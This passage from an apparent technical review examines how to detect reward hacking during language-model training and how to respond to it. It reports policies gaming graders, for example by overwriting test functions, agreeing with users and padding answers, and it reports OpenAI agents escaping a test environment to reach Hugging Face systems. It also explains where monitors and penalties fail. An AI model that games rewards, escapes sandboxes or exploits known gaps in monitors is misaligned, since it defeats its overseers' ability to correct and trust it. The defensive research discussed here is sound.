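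The full system adds two detectors to the stress test. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and the other looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. The researchers also collected 150 examples of each of three exploits that don't depend on format. The table shows the share of exploits that each method caught.

| Exploit | Stress test alone | Correlation with human ratings | Full system |
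|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

The stress test detects the kind of exploit it was built for but misses most others. Most detections of false claims and flattery come from the correlation detector, which needs human ratings. Without new ratings, the system would mainly detect formatting tricks.

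Within that scope, the stress test was fairly robust to changes in the method. With three new kinds of rewriting, such as reordering sentences or switching between formal and casual language, the full system's F1 fell only from 0.734 to 0.709. The same thresholds also worked on Mistral and Qwen models.

The paper gives two sets of overall results: a precision of 74.2% with a recall of 78.6%, and a precision of 71.7% with a recall of 75.2%. The lower pair is the more plausible average, because the higher pair is identical to the result for summarisation with GPT-4, the best of the eight combinations of task and judge in one table. The detailed results are even less certain, because they divide 1,200 examples among 32 combinations. If the examples were spread evenly, each combination had about 38, of which six or seven contained exploitation, too few for the separate recall figures that the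 paper gives to three decimal places.

According to the appendix, the 78.4% precision on games and robots came from the six older detectors, so the evidence for the stress test comes from the language model experiments.

### The three-checkpoint lead

Shihab and colleagues report that the system raised an alarm a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality, and between two and four checkpoints before in the middle half of cases. They counted a decline as noticeable once the human win rate fell below 50%. Quality may have peaked well before that, so an alarm can come three checkpoints before a noticeable decline and still come after overoptimization has begun.

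The paper describes two alarms in detail, both from the correlation detector. In summarisation, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth, and the detector raised an alarm at the fourth. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, it raised one at the third. But the protocol reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration, when the detector has no alarm rule. The researchers may have calculated these alarms afterwards. If so, a developer following the protocol would have received them later.

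The correlation can also fall because training has succeeded. Suppose human ratings measure quality exactly, quality has a standard deviation of 1 across answers, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.65. The correlation is then 0.84. If training removes the bad answers and halves the spread in quality, the correlation falls to 0.61, although the judge's errors are no larger than before. Bai and colleagues observed a similar drop in a reward model's accuracy, from 74% on comparisons mostly from their early models to 67% on those from RLHF-trained ones. They attribute this to better answers being harder to rank.

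The number of ratings also matters. With 100 ratings at the start and 50 at a later checkpoint, a fall in correlation from 0.84 to 0.69 is only about two standard errors. A drop of roughly this size set off the GPT-4 alarm.

### Costs and remaining baselines

The methods differ in where they put the expense.

| Method | Extra computing | Human labels | Assumption about healthy training |
|---|---|---|---|
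| Two reward models | One more model to train and run | No new ones, but each model learns from half the data | The gap between the scores grows slowly |
| Ensemble of five | Four more models to train and run | No new ones | Disagreement stays near its early level |
| EvalStop | A benchmark run at each evaluation | None if a program can mark the benchmark | The evaluation score doesn't fall twice in a row |
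| Stress test | Ten rewritten versions and ten more scores per answer | 100 for calibration, more to track correlation | Scores depend on content more than on format |

Shihab and colleagues report that their system takes up 2.1% of training time. The stress test takes about 0.8 seconds per answer, so checking 500 answers one after another takes nearly seven minutes. That is practical at ten checkpoints but probably not at every training step. In the EvalStop simulator, evaluating a large model takes five minutes. Six evaluations would take half an hour, and twenty would take an hour and forty minutes, a considerable addition to a run of up to six hours.

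All of these methods need a baseline to some degree. The gap between two reward models and the disagreement in an ensemble both grow in healthy runs, so a developer needs to know how much growth to expect. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, the starting level of disagreement also depended heavily on label noise, so no single threshold suits every ensemble.

EvalStop needs the least history because it compares each evaluation only with the previous one. A developer still has to know how noisy the benchmark is and whether scores might level off in a healthy run.

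The stress test can check a single answer without earlier scores, because it compares the answer with rewritten versions of itself. Setting the threshold does require a baseline. Shihab and colleagues chose 0.6 using human labels. They also tried an adaptive threshold at the 90th percentile of recent values of G, which worked almost as well and needed no labels. However, the adaptive threshold would flag about a tenth of the answers even in a steady, healthy run. If formatting tricks spread slowly, it would rise with them, just as a moving average of the scores does.

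## How early and how reliably can a detector warn?

A detector that monitors training makes a decision at every step, so even a tiny error rate adds up. Suppose a healthy run has 10,000 steps and the alarm goes off whenever a batch's z-score exceeds 3. A normally distributed z-score does this with a probability of 0.135%, so the developer should expect

10,000 × 0.00135 = 13.5 false alarms

Watching ten statistics this way raises the expected number of false alarms to 135, though some will occur at the same step. If the z-scores are independent, a single statistic needs a threshold of about 4.4 instead of 3 to keep the chance of any false alarm during the run to 5%.

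### When exploits are rare, most alarms are false

A detector's precision depends on how common exploitation is in the data. In the tests on games and robots, Shihab and colleagues reported a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%, with exploitation in 21.3% of the episodes. These numbers imply a false positive rate of 6.1%. Out of 1,000 episodes, 213 contain exploitation, and the detector flags 174 of them. With a precision of 78.4%, it must flag 174/0.784 = 222 episodes in total, so it wrongly flags 48 of the 787 clean episodes.

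Now suppose that only 1% of episodes contain exploitation and the detector works exactly as before:

| Per 1,000 episodes | 21.3% exploit | 1% exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting episodes | 213 | 10 |
| Caught (81.7%) | 174 | 8.2 |
| Clean episodes | 787 | 990 |
| False alarms (6.1%) | 48 | 60 |
| Precision | 78% | 12% |

When 1% of cases involve exploitation, seven out of eight alarms are false. A rate this low is more realistic for an early warning, because most exploits are rare when they begin. Shihab and colleagues estimate that a stricter threshold would raise precision to 85–90% and lower recall to 65–70%, but at 1% exploitation, precision would be only 17–25%.

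The total number of flags can be informative even when most individual flags are wrong. Among 10,000 clean answers, this detector would flag about 609, with a standard deviation of 24. If 1% of the answers exploited the scorer, the detector would flag about 76 more, which is a clear signal. But a harmless change in the prompts that raised the false positive rate from 6.1% to 6.9% would add about as many flags.

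### Fewer false alarms mean a longer delay

Quality engineers describe an alarm by its average run length, the average number of steps until it goes off. This should be long in a healthy training run and short after exploitation begins, when it is the average detection delay. Raising the threshold makes it longer in both cases.

The table compares the single-batch z-score rule with a CUSUM, the cumulative sum introduced earlier, when the average shifts permanently. The values are approximate and assume independent, normally distributed z-scores. The CUSUM's allowance k is half the shift, the best choice if the developer knows the size of the shift.

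| Average steps between false alarms | z-score rule, shift of 1 SD | CUSUM, shift of 1 SD | CUSUM, shift of 0.5 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55 | 10 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 305 | 15 | 49 |
| 100,000 | 1,800 | 20 | 67 |

For the CUSUM, making false alarms ten times rarer costs only about 5 extra steps for the larger shift and 18 for the smaller one. The general rule is roughly

delay ≈ log(average run length in a healthy run) / D

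where D is the KL divergence between the shifted and the normal distribution of one z-score, or δ²/2 for a shift of δ standard deviations. The statistician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, when false alarms are very rare, no detector can do substantially better than this in the worst case. Halving the size of the shift therefore makes the delay about four times as long, and no clever choice of statistic on the same z-scores gets around it.

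If false alarms come an average of 10,000 steps apart, a training run of 10,000 steps has about a 63% chance of at least one. Lowering that chance to 5% requires an average of about 195,000 steps between false alarms. At that setting, the CUSUM needs 21 steps to detect the larger shift and 73 to detect the smaller one.

Shihab and colleagues report average detection delays of 8.7 to 15.2 episodes across their three studies. That would be fast for exploitation that mostly develops over hundreds of episodes. But they give no rule for deciding when a gradual exploit starts, and the delay would be longer if they counted from its first appearance. Exploits that the detector never catches presumably don't enter the average.

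### Tests that allow constant checking

An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data. If a developer tests the average of all z-scores so far at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is 5% for one test. It rises to about 53% if they repeat the test after each of 1,000 batches, and approaches 100% as they keep testing.

Sequential tests avoid this. One kind keeps a running likelihood ratio M, which starts at 1. After each batch, the monitor multiplies M by the probability of the new z-score if the average has shifted, divided by its probability if nothing has changed. For a shift of δ standard deviations:

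log M_t = log M_(t−1) + δ·z_t − δ²/2

In a healthy run, the expected value of M stays at 1. By Ville's inequality (1939), a non-negative quantity of this kind has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so setting the alarm at M = 20 gives at most a 5% chance of a false alarm during the run, no matter how long the run is or when the developer looks.

This test is slow to detect exploits that start late, as they usually do. With δ = 1, log M rises by 0.5 per step on average after the shift, so an exploit present from the start triggers the alarm in about 7 steps. If the exploit begins after 500 healthy steps, log M has fallen to around −250 by then and needs about 500 more steps to return to zero. The CUSUM with k = 0.5 is the same sum with negative values reset to zero, which keeps the delay short but gives up the guarantee for the whole run.

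A developer can keep the guarantee by starting a new test at every step and adding up the tests' weighted values. If each of 10,000 tests has a weight of 1/10,000, the total still starts at 1, so Ville's inequality applies. A test that starts when the exploit does has to grow 200,000-fold to bring the total to 20. This takes roughly 25 steps, only slightly more than the CUSUM needs with the same 5% risk.

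This assumes that healthy z-scores average zero. The guarantee covers repeated checking but not drift, so if they average 0.6, log M rises by 0.1 per step and the simple test raises a false alarm after about 30 steps. In the invented run used earlier, where honest learning adds 0.02 points per step and the chance variation is 0.1, a baseline three steps out of date is enough to raise the average to 0.6.

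### Eight detectors on the same six runs

Few published studies compare several detectors on the same training runs. The most useful comparison is by Wang and colleagues, who also used their rubric-based experiments with a biased judge to test whether eight detectors could tell from the training logs when exploitation began.

Two of the detectors were versions of RHDA, a purpose-built agent that compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about the exploit, measures how often it occurs and narrows down when it began. Four ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on different language models. The last two were fixed monitors that read three answers, with the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. One also received the proxy scores.

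| Detector | Average error in onset (steps) | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 20 | 0 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 33 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 45 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 46 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 70 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | 72 | 3 |
| Fixed monitor with proxy scores | 100 | 3 |

The averages cover only the runs in which a detector raised an alarm. Both fixed monitors missed all three runs on medical questions, and seeing the scores didn't help. Comparing answers across steps probably mattered more, since a single answer that ends with a little self-praise looks harmless.

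These errors don't measure detection delay, because the agents worked on finished logs and could use the policy's later behavior to date the onset. An agent that dates the onset to within 6 steps might have needed another 100 steps of data to notice anything during training. The comparison also gives no false alarm rate because it includes no healthy runs, although two of the eight policies Wang and colleagues trained never exploited the judge and could have served as a test.

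Some onset estimates were much too early. Claude Code with Haiku placed one onset at step 158, about 300 steps before the reference. In live monitoring, an alert at that step would have been a false alarm, even though the onset did come later.

The reference step depends on how it is defined. Wang and colleagues required both a gap between the scores with and without the hidden bonus and a minimum share of the exploit among the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result. For the medical run with a preference for certain words, the 12 results fell within 4 steps of each other. For the run with a preference for a three-part format, they ranged from step 301 to step 443. RHDA's answer for that run was step 383, which is 82 steps late compared with the earliest result but could be reasonable under other thresholds.

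Even by the earliest of these dates, the exploit already appeared in at least 15% of the top-scoring answers. In every run except the format run, its incidence rose by at least 40% over the 100 steps after onset. A warning that comes 50 steps late would therefore miss much of the period when stopping loses little training progress.

### Who decided what counts as an exploit?

Precision, recall and accuracy measure agreement with a set of labels, so the same score means different things when the labels come from different sources. Shihab and colleagues used three experts to label their data, Pan and colleagues used one of their own researchers, the InfoRM experiments used GPT-4, and EvalStop's labels came from the simulator that generated the data.

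Label errors limit the measured accuracy of even a perfect detector. Suppose 21.3% of episodes contain exploitation and labellers mislabel 5% of all episodes at random. Out of 1,000 episodes, they would correctly label 202 exploiting episodes and wrongly label 39 clean ones as exploiting. A perfect detector would flag none of those 39, so its measured recall would be 84%. If only 1% of episodes contained exploitation, its measured recall would be 16%, because most of the episodes labelled as exploiting would be clean.

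If a detector makes the same mistakes as the labellers, its measured accuracy will be too high. The extreme case is a detector that helped to make the labels. For the 13,091 episodes that experts did not check, Shihab and colleagues counted an episode as exploitation if at least three of their six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and calculate accuracy only on the experts' labels. But they also used those labels to choose the detectors' thresholds, with cross-validation, so the results may be slightly optimistic.

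The three-vote rule counted about 24% of the unchecked episodes as exploitation. Another 18% had one or two votes, and it is unclear whether these were subtle exploits or false alarms. The answer makes a large difference to any estimate of how common exploitation is.

Language models seem to be decent at labelling obvious exploits. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) studied programming tasks in which agents could cheat by hardcoding answers or editing the tests. They checked a language-model judge against human review and found it highly effective in unambiguous cases. Adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Ambiguous cases are harder, and Pan and colleagues left them out of Polynomaly.

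In Wang and colleagues' rubric experiments, five of the paper's authors labeled 120 answers on a three-level scale without knowing which training steps the answers came from. Pairs of authors gave the same label 85% of the time. They knew which exploit to look for, so agreement would probably be lower among people who had to discover it themselves.

### Detectors tuned on known exploits

Researchers can label only the exploits they recognise, so they tune and test detectors on known exploits. The measured accuracy is weak evidence of how well a detector would catch an exploit that nobody has thought of.

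*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark that combines eleven public datasets of exploiting and honest answers, gives some idea of how large this problem is. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to recognise exploits. Fine-tuning raised its AUROC from 0.783 to 0.997 when the test answers came from the same six sources as the training answers. When they left one source out of training and tested on that source, the average AUROC rose only from 0.859 to 0.895.

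Results varied widely around this average. On one omitted source, fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.745 to 0.984. On another, School of Reward Hacks, it lowered the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.729, making the detector worse at finding an unfamiliar kind of exploit. The detector also assigned much higher confidence to some of its mistakes. Even these tests use exploits that someone had already found and documented.

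Quan and colleagues also tested six general language models, without special training, on 5,021 transcripts. The best had an AUROC of 0.962, and false positive rates ranged from 2.2% to 35.3%. If 1% of answers exploit the scorer, a detector with a false positive rate of 2.2% will be right about at most 31% of the answers it flags, even if it catches every exploit. With a false positive rate of 35.3%, it will be right about at most 3%.

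The four strongest models with results for all six sources were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long transcripts of agents using tools than on the rest. The sources differ in many other ways, so tool use may not be the cause. Judges can do better on TRACE, one of these datasets, if they see contrasting transcripts side by side, as in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026). That fits with RHDA's advantage over the fixed monitors.

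### Finding exploits while they are still rare

Ideally, a developer would find an exploit before it changes any average. One possible clue is whether the overrated feature already tends to appear in successful answers. Wang and colleagues measured this in the first 60 training steps with an odds ratio, which is the odds of the feature appearing in successful answers divided by its odds of appearing in unsuccessful ones. If 4% of successful answers and 2% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the ratio is about 2.

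Exploitation began between steps 68 and 116 in the three runs with ratios from 0.91 to 1.09, and between steps 301 and 478 in the three with ratios from 0.53 to 0.86, plausibly because training on good answers also reinforces any features that accompany them. There were only six runs, and to use the ratio a developer has to know both the feature and the true quality of the answers. Still, the ratio could help developers decide which suspected flaws to fix first.

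The research group EleutherAI tried to measure rare exploits directly. Ordinary sampling is hopeless for very rare ones: for an exploit that occurs once in a million answers, a developer needs about 3 million answers for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Importance sampling instead draws answers from a second model that exploits often, then corrects for the difference:

estimated rate = average of E · p(y)/q(y)

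Here y is the opening of the model's reasoning, p(y) is its probability under the monitored model, q(y) is its probability under the second model, and E is 1 if the answer that follows is an exploit and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the monitored model opens one in a million answers with "I could just read the expected output", and exploits in half of those cases. A second model uses this opening 10% of the time, so about 100 of its 1,000 sampled openings are this one. The monitored model continues each of them, and about 50 of the answers are exploits. Each exploit is weighted by the monitored model's probability of using the opening divided by the second model's, which is 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. The estimated exploit rate is therefore 50 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in 2 million, which matches the true rate. Direct sampling would need 2 million answers on average to find one example.

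The method works well only if the second model's openings are also fairly natural for the monitored one. To achieve this, EleutherAI fine-tunes a copy of the monitored model on solutions that contain exploits but no reasoning, a technique it calls reasoning interpolation. The copy then writes reasoning before it answers. This reasoning still resembles the original model's because the fine-tuning didn't train it directly, but it often leads to an exploit. At the first checkpoint, 100-word openings from such a copy led to exploits 18.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for openings from a fine-tuned model of another family and 0.9% for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

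The experiments gave GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, programming problems whose checkers had deliberate flaws. One checker, for example, skipped all its tests if the code contained a certain phrase. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on some types of exploit and measured how often it used other types. The model therefore learned from examples of exploits instead of discovering them through reinforcement learning.

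| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

A low estimate of the exploit rate can't show that a run is safe, because the estimates were far too low early in training. EleutherAI puts the error at two to five orders of magnitude over the first three checkpoints in the table. At checkpoint 1 the estimate was about 100,000 times too small, though the measured rate there is uncertain because it comes from two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. The estimate also fell a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the real rate was rising.

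The early estimates were wrong because the fine-tuned copy supplies openings that lead to deliberate exploits, while most exploits at that stage seem to have been accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploiting answers contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning, and the model seems to have written code that happened to trigger the flaw. By checkpoint 44, only 16.7% lacked such words.

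The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used it to predict which types of exploit would eventually appear in more than 10% of answers. With data up to step 5 or 6, the AUROC was 0.90, and with data up to step 12 or 14 it was 1.00. At that point, exploits made up less than 0.5% of answers. If each gained 4 points, as in the earlier example, they would raise the average score by less than 0.02, well within the chance variation of a batch of 500.

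This prediction task was easy, as EleutherAI acknowledges. There were 6 cases in which an exploit took hold and 10 in which it didn't, and 8 of those 10 came from models trained on unrelated data, so the method mainly had to distinguish a model trained on exploits from models that weren't. Only two cases tested the harder question of which exploits a single model would learn, and two correct answers could easily be luck.

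The copy also has to learn from examples of the exploits the developer wants to predict, and a program has to recognise them. This is feasible for a known flaw in a code checker, but much harder when a reward model overrates a habit nobody has noticed. Rare-event sampling also helps little with a habit like padding, which is too common from the start.

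## What happens when training acts on the alarm?

After an alarm, a developer can pause the run and read the answers without changing what the policy learns. Stopping early or returning to an earlier checkpoint only changes which policy the developer keeps. Dropping or penalising flagged answers changes what the policy learns from them, and repairing the reward model changes the goal of training. Responses that change training can remove an exploit more thoroughly, but they also make training favour exploits that the detector misses.

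### Pausing the run

The most detailed reports of alarms in commercial training are about OpenAI. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that the company's agents escaped a test environment while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity exam, then accessed systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI disclosed this in July 2026 and in August announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to this incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities.

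OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Classifiers read a model's internal activations at every token it samples and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, its reasoning where available and the full sequence of events. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference being monitored.

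Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, its new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is a favourable test because OpenAI built the system with that incident in mind. The article also reports that in September, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

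OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, would make pauses automatic. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend live monitoring with high recall, and priority alerts that contact an on-call person and pause the affected run. Automatic pauses make each false alarm more disruptive. If a false alarm comes every 1,000 steps and each stops the run for an hour, a run of 10,000 steps loses about ten hours.

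The alerts in these accounts are based on activations, reasoning, tool use and transcripts, not on reward scores. They concern actions such as unauthorised access and data theft, so a padded answer would not set them off. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that models must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development, and that the company looks for evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI may well watch reward scores too without having written about it, and other developers' practice may differ.

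### Going back or stopping early

Returning to an earlier checkpoint undoes everything the policy has learned since then, good and bad, but leaves the flaw in the reward. No published study seems to have tested this response to an alarm. The nearest evidence comes from *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent exploitation, which trained a small model on programming problems with a known loophole. Without intervention, the model learned the exploit in every run, in about 80 to 100 steps. A developer who goes back to step 60 and changes nothing should therefore expect the same exploit again.

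The developer also has to choose a checkpoint from before the exploit began, but even the best agent in the comparison of eight detectors misdated the onset by 20 steps on average. An earlier checkpoint is safer but discards more of what the model learned without the exploit.

Stopping training early keeps the policy from finding the exploit again. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* tested this by training Llama2-7B with an ordinary reward model and using MOP to decide when to stop. MOP is the share of answers whose representations inside the InfoRM reward model are extreme outliers. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the resulting policy beat one from a full run by a considerable margin on both AlpacaFarm and Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. Early stopping also beat a KL penalty set to the best of eight strengths tested.

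The result appears only as a chart of win rates, and the description of the experiment doesn't give the MOP level at which training stopped. If the researchers chose that level after seeing the win rates, a developer starting a new run could not expect to do as well. The advantage over the KL penalty is also a little surprising, because the penalty worked much like early stopping in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

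The same researchers used MOP to choose settings for later runs. MOP rose late in training when InfoRM's information penalty β was below 0.1 and stayed low at 0.1 or above, so choosing β by MOP gave the same value as choosing it by win rate. That agreement matters because a developer who tries many settings and keeps the one with the fewest alarms may otherwise have picked a setting that produces exploits the detector misses.

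### Dropping or penalising flagged answers

*Steering RL Training* compares the two most direct ways of using an alarm in training. The project trained Qwen3-4B on 992 LeetCode problems for 200 steps. A solution earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting, but it could also replace the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit this loophole in 0.09% of its answers. After training, it exploited the loophole in 79% of evaluation answers. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function.

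Screening removes flagged answers from the update, so the policy learns nothing from them. The penalty subtracts 3 points from each flagged answer, which cancels the reward for passing. The benchmark combined each method with four kinds of monitor. The first ran the original tests, so its verdicts were always correct. The second was the same monitor with some verdicts reversed at random, so it was right 90% or 70% of the time. The third was a probe, a simple classifier trained on the starting model's internal activations, and the fourth was a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5.

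The table shows how much the policies exploited the loophole after training, with three runs for each combination.

| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 100% | About 0% | 0.9% |
| Ground truth, some verdicts reversed | 90% | 15% on average; one run exploited | Less effective than the penalty |
| Probe | 80% | 0% | One run exploited |
| Language-model judge | About 50% | No run above 20% | Two runs exploited |

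The penalty prevented exploitation more reliably than screening. Across all monitors, exploitation rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. Even with perfect screening, it rose to 0.9%, probably because screening removed the exploits but kept correct answers that also replaced the test function. Those answers earned full reward, so the habit of replacing the function continued to spread. The penalty discouraged exploits, and the habit did not grow in the same way.

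False alarms made both methods worse at teaching the policy to program. Policies trained with less accurate monitors solved fewer problems at the end of training, with a correlation between accuracy and problems solved of 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for the penalty. At equal monitor accuracy, screening left the policy 2.3 percentage points better at programming, so a developer with a mediocre monitor has to choose between stronger protection and better learning. With perfect monitors, both methods produced policies that outperformed one trained without any loophole. The researchers did not expect this and have no firm explanation.

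### How large does a penalty have to be?

The failed penalty run shows how a monitor that is right 90% of the time can still let an exploit spread. Nine in ten exploits earned only the 0.5 points for formatting, but the tenth earned the full 3.5. On average, an exploit was worth

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points

An honest but wrong solution earned 0.5, so exploiting was still better than failing. With a penalty of 4 points, an exploit would have been worth −0.1 on average. More generally, if a monitor catches a share q of exploits and a passing solution earns R points, exploiting is worse than failing only if

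penalty > R / q

For R = 3 and q = 0.9, the penalty has to exceed 3.33 points. For q = 0.5, it has to exceed 6 points, and every honest solution the monitor wrongly flags loses that much too.

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with others to the same problem, so the problem's difficulty matters too. If the policy solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, its honest answers score 1.1 on average, and an exploit that scores 0.8 is below average. If it never solves the problem, its honest answers average 0.5, and the same exploit is above average. An inadequate penalty therefore encourages exploitation mainly on problems that are too hard for the policy.

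Screening can also fail when the monitor flags too many honest answers, because the exploits it misses then make up a larger share of what remains. Suppose a batch of 256 answers contains 40 exploits and the monitor misses 4 of them. If it flags no honest answers, the missed exploits are 4 of the 220 remaining answers, or 2%. If it also flags 80% of the honest answers, they are 4 of 47, or 9%. Most of the other answers are wrong and earn little, so the missed exploits have a large influence on the update. In one run with the probe, the monitor eventually screened out more than half of all answers, and exploits came to dominate the rest.

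Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor will work. The judge was right only about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of exploits and still gave useful protection when used as a penalty. The probe did better at 80% accuracy than the ground-truth monitor at 90%. The researchers suggest that the probe may respond to early signs of exploitation as well as to finished exploits. With three runs per combination, the difference could also be due to luck.

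### A penalty on distance inside the reward model

A penalty doesn't need a threshold. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* also tested a version that grows with an answer's Mahalanobis distance D from the starting model's answers:

reward = score − γ · D

The best results came with γ = 0.1. In a 128-dimensional latent space, a typical answer from the starting model has a distance D of about 11.3. At this setting, an answer with a D of 16 loses about 0.47 points more than the typical answer, whatever the reason it is far away.

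The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred policies trained with InfoRM and this penalty, counting ties as half a win. A rate of 50% means the two policies did equally well.

| Model | No penalty: helpfulness | No penalty: harmlessness | KL penalty: helpfulness | KL penalty: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 52.0% | 61.5% | 72.0% | 52.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 52.5% | 62.9% | 72.8% | 53.0% |
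| Mistral-7B | 56.1% | 60.9% | 67.4% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.7% | 57.6% | 67.1% | 52.1% |

The distance penalty helped most on harmlessness prompts, where some exploitation remained with InfoRM alone, and it did not worsen results on helpfulness prompts. In another test with twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts, exploitation was rarer and the win rate on harmlessness prompts was only 54%.

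On harmlessness prompts, the distance penalty was only slightly better than the KL penalty. Its large advantage came on helpfulness prompts, where the KL penalty seems to have held back useful changes. These results are therefore better evidence that the distance penalty interferes little with useful changes than that it stops more exploitation.

MOP also stayed low in these runs, but this is weak evidence because the penalty directly reduces the distance from which MOP is calculated. The win rates are better evidence because GPT-4 judged the responses without access to the distances, though it may favor some of the same traits as the reward model.

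### Repairing the reward model or adding an auditor

The most far-reaching response is to collect exploits, retrain the reward model to score them correctly and continue training with the new model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares this repair with a method that leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a second network, the auditor.

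Their method first trains a policy solely to find exploits. A second network, the auditor, takes the reward model's internal vector for an answer and estimates the probability A that the answer is genuine. The policy earns reward for a high proxy score and a high A, with a KL penalty to keep the text plausible. The two networks train in turns, and a store of earlier exploits keeps the auditor from forgetting them.

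The auditor needs examples of both kinds. Genuine examples are the preferred answers in the preference data, checked against a separate measure for each task. Exploits are harder to identify, because some of the searching policy's high-scoring answers may really be good. The method ranks them by

suspicion = (1 − C) · G

G is the amount by which a new answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. C is the cosine similarity between two directions inside the reward model, one from the rejected answer to the preferred one and the other from the rejected answer to the new one. Suppose the preferred answer scores 3, the rejected one 1 and the new one 6, so G = 1.5. If the new answer lies in nearly the same direction as the preferred one, with C = 0.9, its suspicion is 0.15. If C = 0.2, its suspicion is 1.2.

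In the second stage, a new policy trains normally while the auditor stays fixed and scales its reward:

gated reward = score · A^γ

With γ = 2, an answer that scores 5 keeps 4.05 points if A = 0.9 and only 0.2 points if A = 0.2. The formula works only for scores above zero. If an exploit scores −5, a gate with A = 0.2 raises its reward to −0.2. The paper's scores seem to lie between 0 and 1, which avoids this problem, but a developer with raw Bradley-Terry scores would first have to choose a zero point, and preference data don't determine one.

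Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of exploitation on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Measure | Starting model | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a user's wrong objection | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
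| Length of summaries (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 261 | 184 | 157 |
| Exploits programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Solves programming problems | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The auditor reduced exploitation the most on all three models and kept nearly all of the gain in helpfulness. Retraining the reward model on the searching policy's exploits also helped a good deal.

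The auditor trained against the searching policy over many rounds, whereas the reward model was retrained only once. This is a more likely explanation for the remaining difference than the one Beigi and colleagues give, which is that the retrained reward model is a one-time fix while the auditor acts throughout training. But the auditor is also fixed while the final policy trains, and the retrained reward model also scores every answer. Retraining the reward model several times would make a fairer comparison.

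The figures for the auditor's accuracy are hard to reconcile. For padded summaries, the paper reports that the auditor wrongly flags 4.4% of genuine answers and misses 6.8% of exploits. These error rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.932 × 0.956 = 0.89, but the paper reports 0.79. The two results probably come from different test sets, and it seems safer to rely on the lower AUROC.

A second doubt is that the auditor could have partly learned to recognise the source of an answer, since the genuine answers in its training examples come from the preference data and the exploits come from the searching policy. If it had learned only that, the gate would also have suppressed genuine improvement by the new policy, and there is no sign of this in the helpfulness scores.

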